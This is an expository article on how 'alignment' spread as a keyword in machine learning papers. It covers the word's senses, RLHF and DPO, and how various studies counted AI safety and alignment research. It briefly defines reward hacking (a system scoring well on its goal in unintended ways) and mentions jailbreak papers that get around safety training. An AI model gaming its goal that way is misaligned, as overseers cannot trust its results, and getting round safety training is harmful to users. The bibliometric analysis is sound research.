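# The growth of "alignment" as a keyword in machine learning publications

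## What "alignment" means in machine learning papers, and how papers are counted

In artificial intelligence, alignment means making a system's goals or behaviour match what people intend or value. Researchers who build language models also use the word more narrowly, for tuning a model on human judgements of its answers. The word also has much older technical senses. Translation researchers align the words of two sentences, and medical imaging researchers align scans. Since about 2022 many more machine learning papers, conference tracks and workshops have used the word "alignment", and several groups have tried to count them. Their counts depend heavily on which of these senses a search picks up and which papers it covers.

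### The senses that a search mixes

In machine translation, word alignment is the task of finding which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. One word can correspond to several, as German "übermorgen" does to "the day after tomorrow". *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) explains that statistical translation systems could not easily model a whole sentence at once, so their builders used word alignments to break the job into short phrases with learnable probabilities. Neural systems skip this explicit step, and Li describes the task as niche today. The idea survives in attention, the mechanism by which a neural network weighs different parts of its input, which began as a "soft" alignment between source and target words. Attention is central to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, so this older vocabulary can appear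 in papers unrelated to translation.

In medical imaging, aligning two images means registering them, which has nothing to do with human values. *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* (Borghesi, van Beurden and colleagues, 2026) defines registration as estimating the spatial transformation that brings two images into a common coordinate system. For example, a surgeon may have a three-dimensional CT scan from before an operation and flat X-ray images taken during it. The software searches for the position and rotation at which a simulated X-ray of the scan best matches the real one.

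Models that handle both images and text need to match the two, and researchers call this alignment too. *From Pixels to Prompts*, a 2026 text on such models, describes the usual method, which it calls "contrastive alignment". The model turns N images and their N captions into vectors, compares all N² pairs, and is trained to give the true pairs a high similarity and the mismatched pairs a low one. *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "misalignment" for errors such as calling a green apple red or describing an apple on a table as floating in the air. A search for "misalignment" meant to find papers on deceptive models will therefore also return papers on errors like these. Shu and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback among the remedies, so a single paper can use a standard AI alignment technique to fix an image-captioning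 fault.

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two information processing systems agree. The systems may be two neural networks, a network and a brain, or two people. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) uses "alignment" in this sense, although its title doesn't show this. It takes 1,024 images with captions, finds the ten nearest neighbours of each image inside a vision model and of each caption inside a language model, and compares the two lists.

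Value alignment, the sense closest to public debate, means building a system that shares, or at least acts on, human values. The linguist Mark Liberman looked into the term's origins in a July 2025 post on the blog Language Log, *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*. He accepted a reader's suggestion that the AI usage comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky or his circle, who had earlier spoken of "friendly AI". He also found that the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt had written in 1976 of an alignment between what people do and what their culture expects of them, which seemed to him exactly the same idea. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines alignment more formally, as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank different outcomes. It leaves open whose ranking should count, and whether that ranking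 should rest on preferences, wellbeing or ethics.

Some papers combine these senses. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) reports that agents whose representations agree more with people's also learn human values faster and more safely, which links representational alignment to value alignment. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) says the word has become a "catch-all term" even within language research, and its own keyword search returned many irrelevant papers.

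### RLHF and DPO

The remaining sense is preference tuning, which means training a model on human or AI judgements of which outputs are better. Many recent papers are about it, and most of the discussion concerns two methods.

RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to act in ways that the reward model scored highly. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. For language models, the standard version comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions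 with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers fitted a reward model r to these rankings, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Finally, they trained the language model by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on.

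DPO, or direct preference optimization, removes the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds on the fact that the last stage of RLHF has an exact solution in theory. If β is the weight on the penalty and π_ref the starting model, the best possible model gives answer y to prompt x the probability π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, but calculating it takes far too much computation. Solving the equation for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Human preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l is then −log σ(β log[π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)]), which requires only the language model, its starting version and a file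 of preference pairs. In the paper's tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was at least as good as existing methods at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue. It is also much simpler to implement, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) stresses this advantage along with more stable training.

### How "aligning" a model came to mean tuning it

Christiano and colleagues presented RLHF as a way to communicate complex goals to a machine, not as alignment. They mentioned other writers' recent concern about "misalignment between our values and the objectives" of such systems, which better communication might ease. The researchers who applied the method to text used similar language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) names the method in its title but does not mention alignment there. The abstract of *Learning to summarize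 from human feedback* (2020) describes training a model to "optimize for human preferences", and does not use the word either.

A December 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic shows the change. They put "alignment" in the title and defined an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They compared three ways to produce one: giving a model a long prompt with examples of good behaviour, training it to imitate good answers, and training it to rank answers by human preference. They wrote that preference-ranking models had "a natural role in alignment research". They were also worried about "truly devastating results" from more powerful future systems, and argued that the best way to study those systems was to align present ones first. In an appendix, they warned that people "often mean subtly different things" by "alignment".

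Three months later Ouyang and colleagues described their work as aligning language models with what users intend, by fine-tuning with human feedback. They called the usual training objective, predicting the next word on a web page, "misaligned" because it differs from following instructions helpfully and safely. They called RLHF their "alignment procedure" and the drop in performance it caused on other tasks an "alignment tax". They wrote that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In a footnote they added that companies commonly fine-tune deployed models on human data, but to get good performance on a specific use, not to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems. The same training run could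 therefore count as alignment research or as ordinary product work depending on its purpose, which a keyword search cannot detect.

In April 2022 another Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied RLHF to the same goal. It called helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness a pragmatic definition of an aligned assistant, and raised the concern that its techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface". Later publications mostly use the term without such reservations. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DPO as "an alternative alignment method". In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe "post-training and alignment" as a stage in building a model, and list "alignment data" alongside pretraining and instruction-tuning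 data.

Part of the growth in paper counts may therefore be a change of label. A search for "alignment" could easily miss a 2020 paper on learning from human preferences but would find a 2023 paper on much the same method. The form of the word also matters. Ouyang and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues write "aligning" and "align" but don't use the noun "alignment" in their titles or abstracts, so a search of titles and abstracts for the exact noun misses two of the central papers on preference tuning. A search for anything beginning with "align" finds both, but it also returns many papers about aligning scans or captions.

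### Where the papers appear

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. The big general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence runs AAAI, a conference that covers all of AI. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs an annual meeting, also called ACL, and an online archive, the ACL Anthology, which holds papers from many conferences on language processing.

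A conference contains several kinds of paper. The main track consists of its ordinary peer-reviewed papers. A special track has its own theme and call for papers, and often its own reviewing criteria. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the conference, usually with lighter review, where authors often present early versions of work they later submit to a main track. These terms are not obvious even to other academics. *Tracks* (Liberman, 2025) answers a linguist who asked what a conference "track" was, using the example of AAAI's programme, which lists technical papers, special tracks and workshops separately. A new special track or workshop with "alignment" in its name shows that organizers expect submissions on the subject, but not how many main-track papers deal with it.

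Preprints are papers that authors post online before peer review, or without it. Many later become conference papers. Rafailov and colleagues posted the DPO paper in May 2023, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) cites it in the NeurIPS proceedings of that December. Anyone who adds preprints to conference papers without removing duplicates counts the DPO paper twice. The year can also differ between versions, since a paper posted in autumn may appear at a conference the following year.

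### Measuring how good a search is

Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers in a year, and 50 of them are about AI alignment. The 1,000 papers are the corpus, the set that a study searches or classifies. A search for "alignment" retrieves 80 papers, including 40 of the 50 about AI alignment. The other 40 are about scans, captions and other subjects.

- Precision is the share of retrieved papers that are on the subject: 40 of 80, or 50%.
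- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of papers on the subject that the search retrieves: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of papers not on the subject that the search retrieves by mistake: 40 of 950, or about 4.2%.
- The share of accepted papers is the number on the subject divided by everything the conference accepted: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

Half the search results here are false positives, even though the false positive rate is only 4%, because papers off the subject outnumber those on it by 19 to 1. The same thing will happen in any search that uses a common word to find a rare topic.

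The last measure corrects for the growth of the conference. If the conference accepts 2,000 papers the next year and 100 deal with AI alignment, the count doubles but the share stays the same. Dividing by accepted papers does not correct for changes in the number of false positives, however. Suppose the conference stays at 1,000 papers and image-captioning research becomes fashionable, adding 40 more false hits. The search now retrieves 120 papers instead of 80, an apparent increase of 50%, even though the number of papers on AI alignment has not changed.

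Given both error rates, one can calculate the true share s. In the original example, the search retrieves 8% of all papers, so 0.08 = 0.80 × s + 0.042 × (1 − s), which gives s = 5%. This works only if the two rates hold steady from year to year, which is a strong assumption for a word whose meaning has been changing.

Real searches can be much less precise than the invented one. Borghesi and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for their review of image registration. The search returned 414 records. After removing seven duplicates and screening the rest, first by title and abstract and then in full, they kept 41 papers, about one in ten. Many of the late rejections were near misses: 19 were about registering images of the same dimension, and 12 used deep learning only to prepare the images. Reading the results is enough to measure precision, but recall is harder to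 measure because somebody has to look for relevant papers that the search did not return.

### Liberman's counts across all scholarship

In July 2025, a call for papers for an AAAI special track on AI alignment made Liberman curious about the word. In Language Log's *Alignment*, he listed the number of hits for "alignment" by five-year period in Google's index of research literature, a much wider corpus. He also listed the hits for "results" to control for the growth of the index. The last column below, which is not in his table, inverts his ratio of the two counts and multiplies it by 100.

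| Years | "alignment" | "results" | Ratio ("results" ÷ "alignment") | "alignment" per 100 "results" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 19,000 | 200,000 | 10.53 | 10 |
| 1975–79 | 31,700 | 350,000 | 11.04 | 9 |
| 1980–84 | 56,900 | 355,000 | 6.24 | 16 |
| 1985–89 | 119,999 | 305,000 | 2.54 | 39 |
| 1990–94 | 207,000 | 362,000 | 1.75 | 57 |
| 1995–99 | 363,000 | 546,000 | 1.50 | 66 |
| 2000–04 | 644,000 | 799,000 | 1.24 | 81 |
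| 2005–09 | 1,080,000 | 856,000 | 0.79 | 126 |
| 2010–14 | 1,220,000 | 760,000 | 0.62 | 161 |
| 2015–19 | 1,200,000 | 1,260,000 | 1.05 | 95 |
| 2020–24 | 967,000 | 1,800,000 | 1.86 | 54 |

In the ratio column, Liberman divided the count for "results" by the count for "alignment", so a higher ratio means that "alignment" is rarer relative to "results". The word became relatively more common as the ratio fell from 10.53 to 0.62, then rarer as it rose to 1.86. Between 2010–14 and 2020–24, the raw count for "alignment" fell by about a fifth, from 1.22 million to 967,000, while its frequency relative to "results" fell by two thirds.

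These numbers are only modestly reliable. Liberman called the exercise a quick scan, and the totals look like a search engine's rounded estimates. The counts for the control word, "results", are also odd. They fall from 856,000 to 760,000 in 2010–14, when research output is unlikely to have shrunk, and this exaggerates the peak of "alignment" in the same period. From 2005 to 2014, "alignment" even has more hits than "results", which should appear in almost any empirical paper. The relative fall may therefore be much smaller than two thirds.

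The table is still consistent with a boom in machine learning. The index also includes papers on aligning gene sequences, aligning machine parts and strategic alignment in management. If machine learning had added 50,000 papers containing the word in 2020–24, a very large number for one field, they would make up about 5% of the 967,000 hits. A modest decline in other fields, or a change in how Google estimates its totals, would hide them completely. The five-year periods also obscure the timing, because 2020–24 combines two years before the shift in usage had spread with the first years after it.

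## Counts of AI safety and alignment research up to 2022

Most early counts measured "AI safety", which is broader than alignment and usually also includes robustness (whether a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers), and often fairness. The counts all show that research grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, but their totals differ greatly. For 2017 to 2022, one search of a scholarly database finds 190 documents, while a trained classifier finds about 30,000. Much depends on whether a study starts with a list of topics or with the writings of people who say they work on alignment.

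### Searching by topic

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, divided the field into eleven areas, from AI ethics to reward hacking (a system scoring well on its stated goal in a way nobody intended). They wrote search queries for these areas and adjusted them in the database Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They then ran the same queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar, for papers from 1985 to 2019. They gave no estimate of recall, and they left out some topics, such as verifiability, because every query returned too many irrelevant papers.

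They found a significant increase in research since 2015, with interpretability contributing the most. Value alignment was still a small topic but was growing strongly "from relative obscurity". They named it the most important subfield in the long term, arguing that a system more capable than people would have no incentive to harm people if its goals matched theirs, whereas other safeguards offer no general guarantee against such a system. This is a judgement about the future, which the counts cannot support or refute.

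The results depended heavily on the search queries. To count as interpretability research, a paper needed only the word "interpretable" or "interpretability" together with "artificial intelligence". *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical safety papers, 249, and 929 papers had fuzzy systems, an older technique for reasoning with vague categories, as a keyword. Many of these are probably ordinary applied papers whose authors wanted a readable model. The value alignment query was much stricter. It required "value alignment" or "alignment problem", plus both "artificial" and "ethics", so it would miss a technical paper on learning from human preferences that didn't include the word "ethics".

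Searches for the field's own name find far fewer papers. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and kept 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025, of which 190 date from 2017 to 2022. The yearly number rose from 10 in 2017 to 45 in 2022, then reached 198 in 2024. A phrase search like this mostly finds papers that discuss safety as a subject in itself, because someone who studies how to fool an image classifier, for example, has little reason to write "AI safety" in the abstract.

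In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched for groups of papers linked by citations, so that their results would depend less on wording. They used the Map of Science, which sorts papers into clusters by citation links, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where they worked. They looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people instead of having a programmer specify it. Their keywords included "adversarial example", "human feedback" and "AI alignment". They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI, and narrowed these to 13 by reading titles. They then read a sample of abstracts from each and dropped clusters where fewer than 40% of papers seemed relevant, which left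 eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

Not all of those papers are about safety. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated share of relevant papers gives a total of about 12,700. Clusters made up mainly of AI papers contained over 1.9 million papers, so Toner and Acharya concluded that safety might be less than 1% of AI research.

The largest of the eight clusters, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model fail. The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014 and began growing quickly around 2017. The reward learning clusters are closest to what later became preference tuning, but Toner and Acharya found them an awkward fit because much of the work aims to make robots more responsive to their users. Their estimates were rough here too. The share of relevant papers in one of these clusters is 81% in the main text and 56%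 in the appendix. They also warned that reward learning papers using deep reinforcement learning might be in general reinforcement learning clusters, which they did not count. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on RLHF uses this approach.

They found another cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, which includes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described it in an appendix but left it out of the total because it is not mainly technical. The part of the literature most concerned with catastrophic risk is therefore largely missing from their total.

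### A broad definition and a trained classifier

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes data on research trends. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, published in April 2024, reports about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022. Yearly output grew 315% over that period, and safety made up about 2% of all AI research. Its companion post, *The state of global AI research*, reports about 1.2 million AI articles in total, with growth of 121%. The rounded totals give a safety share of 2.5% rather than 2%. If safety research grew to 4.15 times its 2017 level while AI research grew to 2.21 times, the safety share rose by a factor of about 1.9 in five years.

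ETO counts research on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real conditions. Its definition covers robustness, explainability, bias, testing, monitoring, and alignment with human values and intentions. It usually excludes research agendas, arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean, and most work on privacy. Papers that deal with public policy or mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. Staff left out any article whose relevance was unclear. ETO calls the definition "broad by design", and Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted at the time that it goes well beyond existential risks.

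ETO trained a classifier to apply this definition to over a million articles, which were too many to label by hand. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as relevant or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 simple rules, most of which checked for a keyword or a range of publication years, and used their combined results as rough labels to train the final model. On test articles, the model had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%.

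If these error rates held across the whole corpus, the total would be roughly right, because the false positives and missed papers would nearly cancel (30,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 is about 27,500). But ETO's published accuracy scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were on safety, compared with around 2% of the corpus, so precision across the corpus could be quite different.

The rules about publication years are a bigger problem for measuring growth. If the model learned that recent papers are more likely to be about safety, some of the 315% growth comes from the method itself. The effect may be small, since most of the evidence came from words.

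ETO has updated its figures twice. *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. It reports growth of 312% over that period, with an especially big jump in 2023, but the articles still made up about 2% of AI research. In 2026, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the period to 2019–2024. ETO's current page, *AI safety*, lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of all the articles it counts, which implies a total of about 56,000.

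Joining these releases into one series would be a mistake. The 2018–2023 release attributed 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, to American authors. When the period moved forward a year, that number fell by more than 1,500, even though American output was growing. ETO had meanwhile improved its data on where authors work, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Starting from the alignment community

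*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, by Riedel and Deibel, describes a database of research on the safety of "transformative" AI. They wanted it to help donors compare organizations and to help researchers with this concern find each other's work. They included a paper only if concern about such AI had directly motivated it, and excluded work that would probably have been done anyway. A looser rule, they said, would let in far too many papers on topics such as adversarial examples. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of formal research from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organizations with a safety focus, such as DeepMind and OpenAI. This came to about 360 items, a tiny fraction of ETO's count.

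In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) started with this database and built a much larger collection. They added papers from two other bibliographies and an alignment newsletter, reaching 707 papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning. They also collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site where researchers discuss alignment, and 1,326 posts from blogs and personal websites. The rest included 23 books, 420 newsletter summaries, and several hundred reports, transcripts and wiki entries.

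The growth figures cover only the Alignment Forum and arXiv. Output was very low from 2012, then rose from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to over 400 by 2022. Part of this rise reflects a new place to post, since the Alignment Forum opened only in 2018.

To find subfields, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar texts had similar lists. A clustering algorithm then sorted the articles into five groups, and the researchers named the groups after looking at their most frequent authors and words:

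- alignment foundations, or basic theory (988 articles)
- value alignment, about understanding human preferences and acting on them (670)
- tool alignment, mostly about language models (593)
- agent alignment, mostly about reinforcement learning (567)
- AI governance (383)

They acknowledged that the choice of five was partly subjective. Still, language models account for less than a fifth of the articles in a collection made in early 2022, so preference tuning did not yet dominate what this community called alignment.

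The number of arXiv papers in the dataset fell sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept increasing. The researchers suspected that they had missed recent papers, because their starting list dated from 2020. They trained a classifier to separate their 707 papers from 1,679 others that those papers cited. Given one paper of each kind, it scores the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They ran it on every paper in arXiv's AI section and kept those that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number. With these included, the number of arXiv papers rose as steeply as the number of forum posts.

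The researchers were surely right that papers were missing, but many of the papers they added could be false positives, as in any search for a rare topic. The number of false positives would increase as the arXiv section grew. The researchers chose the cutoff by looking at the scores of forum posts and inspecting individual papers, and they did not report precision for the added papers. The true trend on arXiv is probably between the original and corrected curves.

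### What each starting point misses

| Count | Where it looked | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus, two phrases | 2017–2022 | 190 documents |
| Riedel and Deibel | formal research by 17 safety organizations | 2016–2020 | about 360 items |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment Forum and arXiv, before the classifier | to early 2022 | 2,845 articles |
| Toner and Acharya | eight citation clusters | to 2021 | 15,197 papers |
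| ETO | English-language AI articles | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 articles |

The smaller and larger counts partly cover different texts, so the smaller ones are not simply subsets of the larger. ETO draws on scholarly databases and preprint servers, so it misses nearly all of the 2,138 forum posts. Even if ETO had covered the forums, many of the posts would not have met its definition, because theoretical posts often set out a research agenda or reframe a problem.

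A count that starts from the community has the opposite gap, omitting most research on fairness and robustness by people who have never thought of themselves as alignment researchers, although their methods may matter just as much for safety. It also depends on whom the compilers already know of, so they could easily miss a researcher with the same worries but no link to the listed organizations, newsletters or forum.

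Each group chose a definition that suited its purpose. ETO compares countries and companies across many topics, so it needs a definition that a model can apply to a title and abstract, which rarely reveal why someone did the work. Donors and newcomers to the field care about that motivation. Neither baseline is ideal for measuring the later growth of "alignment", because the broad one is affected by trends in image classification and the narrow one by the habits of a few hundred people.

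### From forums to conferences

Much of the AI safety community's writing never reached a conference. Juric and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only as preprints or in blog posts and comments. They also noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work. Kirchner and colleagues' original collection has three forum posts for every arXiv paper. They found that work on theory and governance tended to appear on the forum, and applied work on arXiv.

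A typical post is a smaller piece of work than a paper, and some people wrote many posts. Stuart Armstrong alone has 154 articles in the foundations group.

Riedel and Deibel counted 82 technical safety papers from all organizations in 2020, down from 92 in 2019, but with blog posts included the total rose from 125 to 161. They listed a shift from formal publication to blogging as one possible cause of the drop in papers, along with the pandemic and delays in finding new papers, but thought the evidence was weak. Their coverage of blog posts was haphazard.

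In *Publish or perish*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger urged safety researchers outside academia to write up their work for machine learning venues, where people they had never met could build on it. The people Krueger spoke to had replied that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, and that they lacked the time and skills to write such papers. One commenter objected that, for some projects, getting into a conference could cut the amount of real research by half or more. Another, who had turned two forum pieces into preprints, said that both needed heavy rewriting. According to a later comment, there had been "significant movement in this direction in the past 2 years".

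Some of the later growth at conferences is therefore probably work that would once have stayed on a forum. None of these studies traced individual pieces from forums to conferences, so the size of this shift is unknown, but even a small one could have affected the counts. Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 1.0% in 2022, when there were 48. Another 40 from forum authors would have nearly doubled that number.

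A move from forums to conferences explains the growth in preference-tuning papers much less well. Christiano and colleagues' paper on RLHF appeared at NeurIPS in 2017, before the Alignment Forum existed, and researchers were already posting applied work of this kind to arXiv. Such a move would mainly add papers on theory and catastrophic risk.

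## A keyword search of the ACL Anthology, 2022 to 2025

The counts up to 2022 mostly measured AI safety in general. Dönmez and Falenska searched for alignment specifically, in language processing papers published since then. They wanted to learn how researchers specify what it means for an AI system to behave in a socially desirable way, rather than to measure growth. But they describe each step of their selection, and annotators read the abstracts that the search returned, so it is possible to calculate how many of the results were about AI alignment.

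### From 34,135 abstracts to 497 papers

Dönmez and Falenska downloaded all 37,260 Anthology entries from 2022 to 5 August 2025. They call these abstracts in the main text, but according to the appendix some entries had no abstract and others had one in another language, which left 34,135 to search. They used seven keywords and shortened some to stems, so that "align" also matches "aligning" and "alignment".

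| Keyword or stem | Titles | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| align | 811 | 3,344 |
| value | 153 | 1,301 |
| prefer | 259 | 1,254 |
| feedback | 223 | 1,005 |
| reinforc | 185 | 757 |
| moral | 59 | 120 |
| sociotech | 0 | 4 |

They also considered "norm", but it returned too many irrelevant papers.

A paper had to match at least two keywords to be selected. "Align" alone occurs in almost one abstract in ten, often in one of its older technical senses. The other keywords are ambiguous too: a value can be a number, teachers give feedback, and recommender systems predict preferences. After checking a sample of 100 papers, Dönmez and Falenska decided that a minimum of two keywords gave the best balance between relevance and the number of papers, which came to 1,089.

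Two common words will often occur together by chance in a corpus of this size. If the seven keywords appeared independently at the frequencies in the table, about 600 abstracts would contain two or more of them. Keywords in real abstracts are not independent, but chance overlap helps explain why so many irrelevant papers matched the search.

Next, they grouped the 1,089 abstracts by topic with a clustering algorithm and removed ten clusters that seemed to be about something else, which left 790 papers. The three largest clusters removed covered models that combine images and text (69 papers), reasoning (38) and machine translation (33). The appendix says this step removed 373 papers, which is probably a mistake, because the difference between 1,089 and 790 is 299 and the removed clusters add up to 298.

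Three master's students in computational linguistics then read the 790 titles and abstracts and judged 497 to be about alignment. They had first practised on 100 papers in two rounds of 50, discussing their disagreements after each round. Their average agreement on whether a paper was about alignment rose from 0.55 to 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the second round, the pair who agreed least scored 0.66. The students labelled the remaining papers individually, so other readers might have reached a somewhat different total.

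### Precision and recall

If the students' judgements are correct, 497 of the 1,089 papers with two keywords were about alignment, a precision of 46%. Removing the off-topic clusters left 790 papers, including the same 497, and raised the precision to 63%.

The first figure is a lower bound, because the students did not read the papers in the removed clusters. Dönmez and Falenska named one of those clusters "Vision-language / multimodal alignment and evaluation". It could easily have included a paper that used RLHF to stop a model from describing objects that weren't in a picture, and the summarization cluster could have included one on tuning summaries to human preferences. If a fifth of the removed papers were about AI alignment, the precision of the keyword search would be 51%.

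Recall is unknown, since nobody read the roughly 33,000 abstracts with fewer than two keywords. At least 2,255 of these contain "align", because at most 1,089 of the 3,344 abstracts with that stem can have passed the two-keyword test. If one in ten of the 2,255 is about AI alignment, the search missed about 225 papers and its recall is at most 69%. If one in four is, recall is below 50%. Dönmez and Falenska say their approach allowed high recall, but they acknowledge that it may miss work that uses other terms, and they report no measurement of recall. Reading a random sample of a few hundred rejected abstracts would give a reasonable estimate.

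Recall probably also differs between kinds of alignment research. "Feedback", "reinforcement" and "preferences" are standard vocabulary in preference tuning, and the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" contains two keywords, so any paper that spells it out passes automatically. A paper on jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, might contain only one keyword, such as "aligned" in a description of the models it attacks. The list also contains no words for deception, interpretability or safety. The search is therefore likely to find a larger share of the work on preference tuning than of the work on catastrophic risk.

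### What the papers align models to

Of the 497 alignment papers, the students classed 206 as purely technical and 291 as "sociotechnical", meaning that they dealt with social aspects of how a model should behave. Dönmez and Falenska dropped ten of the 291 because they involved more than text, which left 281 for the survey. The students also labelled each paper by what the model was meant to be aligned to. They chose their own labels, which the researchers merged into broader categories. A paper could have several labels, so the category counts add up to more than 281.

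| Alignment target | Papers | Share of the 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 69 | 25% |
| Safety | 62 | 22% |
| Culture | 33 | 12% |
| Social and demographic factors | 32 | 11% |
| Personalization | 31 | 11% |
| Morals and ethics | 26 | 9% |
| Factuality and faithfulness | 22 | 8% |
| Bias and fairness | 19 | 7% |
| Values | 15 | 5% |

The remaining categories, including toxicity and political views, have ten papers or fewer each.

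The most frequent label, "underspecified", means the abstract did not make the target clear. Dönmez and Falenska see this as a sign of imprecise thinking in the field, and their closer reading of selected papers supports this view. Some of the 69 papers may name a target in the full text, which the students did not read. Either way, sorting alignment papers by purpose is difficult, because human readers could not identify the target of a quarter of these papers from the abstract, and an automatic classifier working from the same text is unlikely to do much better.

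Safety is the largest named target, but Dönmez and Falenska found that authors use the word for anything from general safety rules to contested questions of bias and ethics. The safety papers they describe mostly test whether a model will refuse harmful requests, even when a user tries to trick it. None of the students' 25 original labels refers to loss of control or deceptive models. Some of the 62 papers labelled "safety" may deal with these risks, but that figure can't be used as a count of catastrophic-risk research.

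### What the sample says about preference tuning

Dönmez and Falenska also automatically sorted the 281 abstracts into ten topics. Two of the topics, RLHF and reward models (39 papers) and preference data and optimization (36), make up the approach they call "preference aggregation and optimization". It is the largest of their seven broad approaches to alignment, with 75 papers, or 27%. These papers typically try to balance several goals that can conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. They usually use people's ratings as a proxy for values, without specifying which values the ratings reflect.

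Preference tuning probably accounts for well over 27% of the 497 papers judged to be about alignment. The survey behind the 27% left out the 206 technical papers, and a new variant of DPO with no particular social aim would normally be one of those. In the earlier clustering of all 1,089 papers, the largest cluster with a clear topic was the 211 papers on preference optimization, RLHF, DPO and reward modelling. If the students had judged all 211 to be about alignment, they would make up 42% of the 497. However, some may have failed that test, and the 285 papers that the algorithm could not assign to a clear topic probably included other preference-tuning papers, so these numbers don't allow a proper estimate.

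Assigning each paper to a single topic is also a problem, because preference tuning is a method and safety is a purpose, and a paper can involve both. *Course-correction: Safety alignment using synthetic preferences* is counted under safety, and a paper on editing a model's knowledge with a form of DPO is counted under factuality. But the preference group includes *Do large language models learn human-like strategic preferences?*, whose title suggests a study of how models behave in strategic situations rather than of preference tuning.

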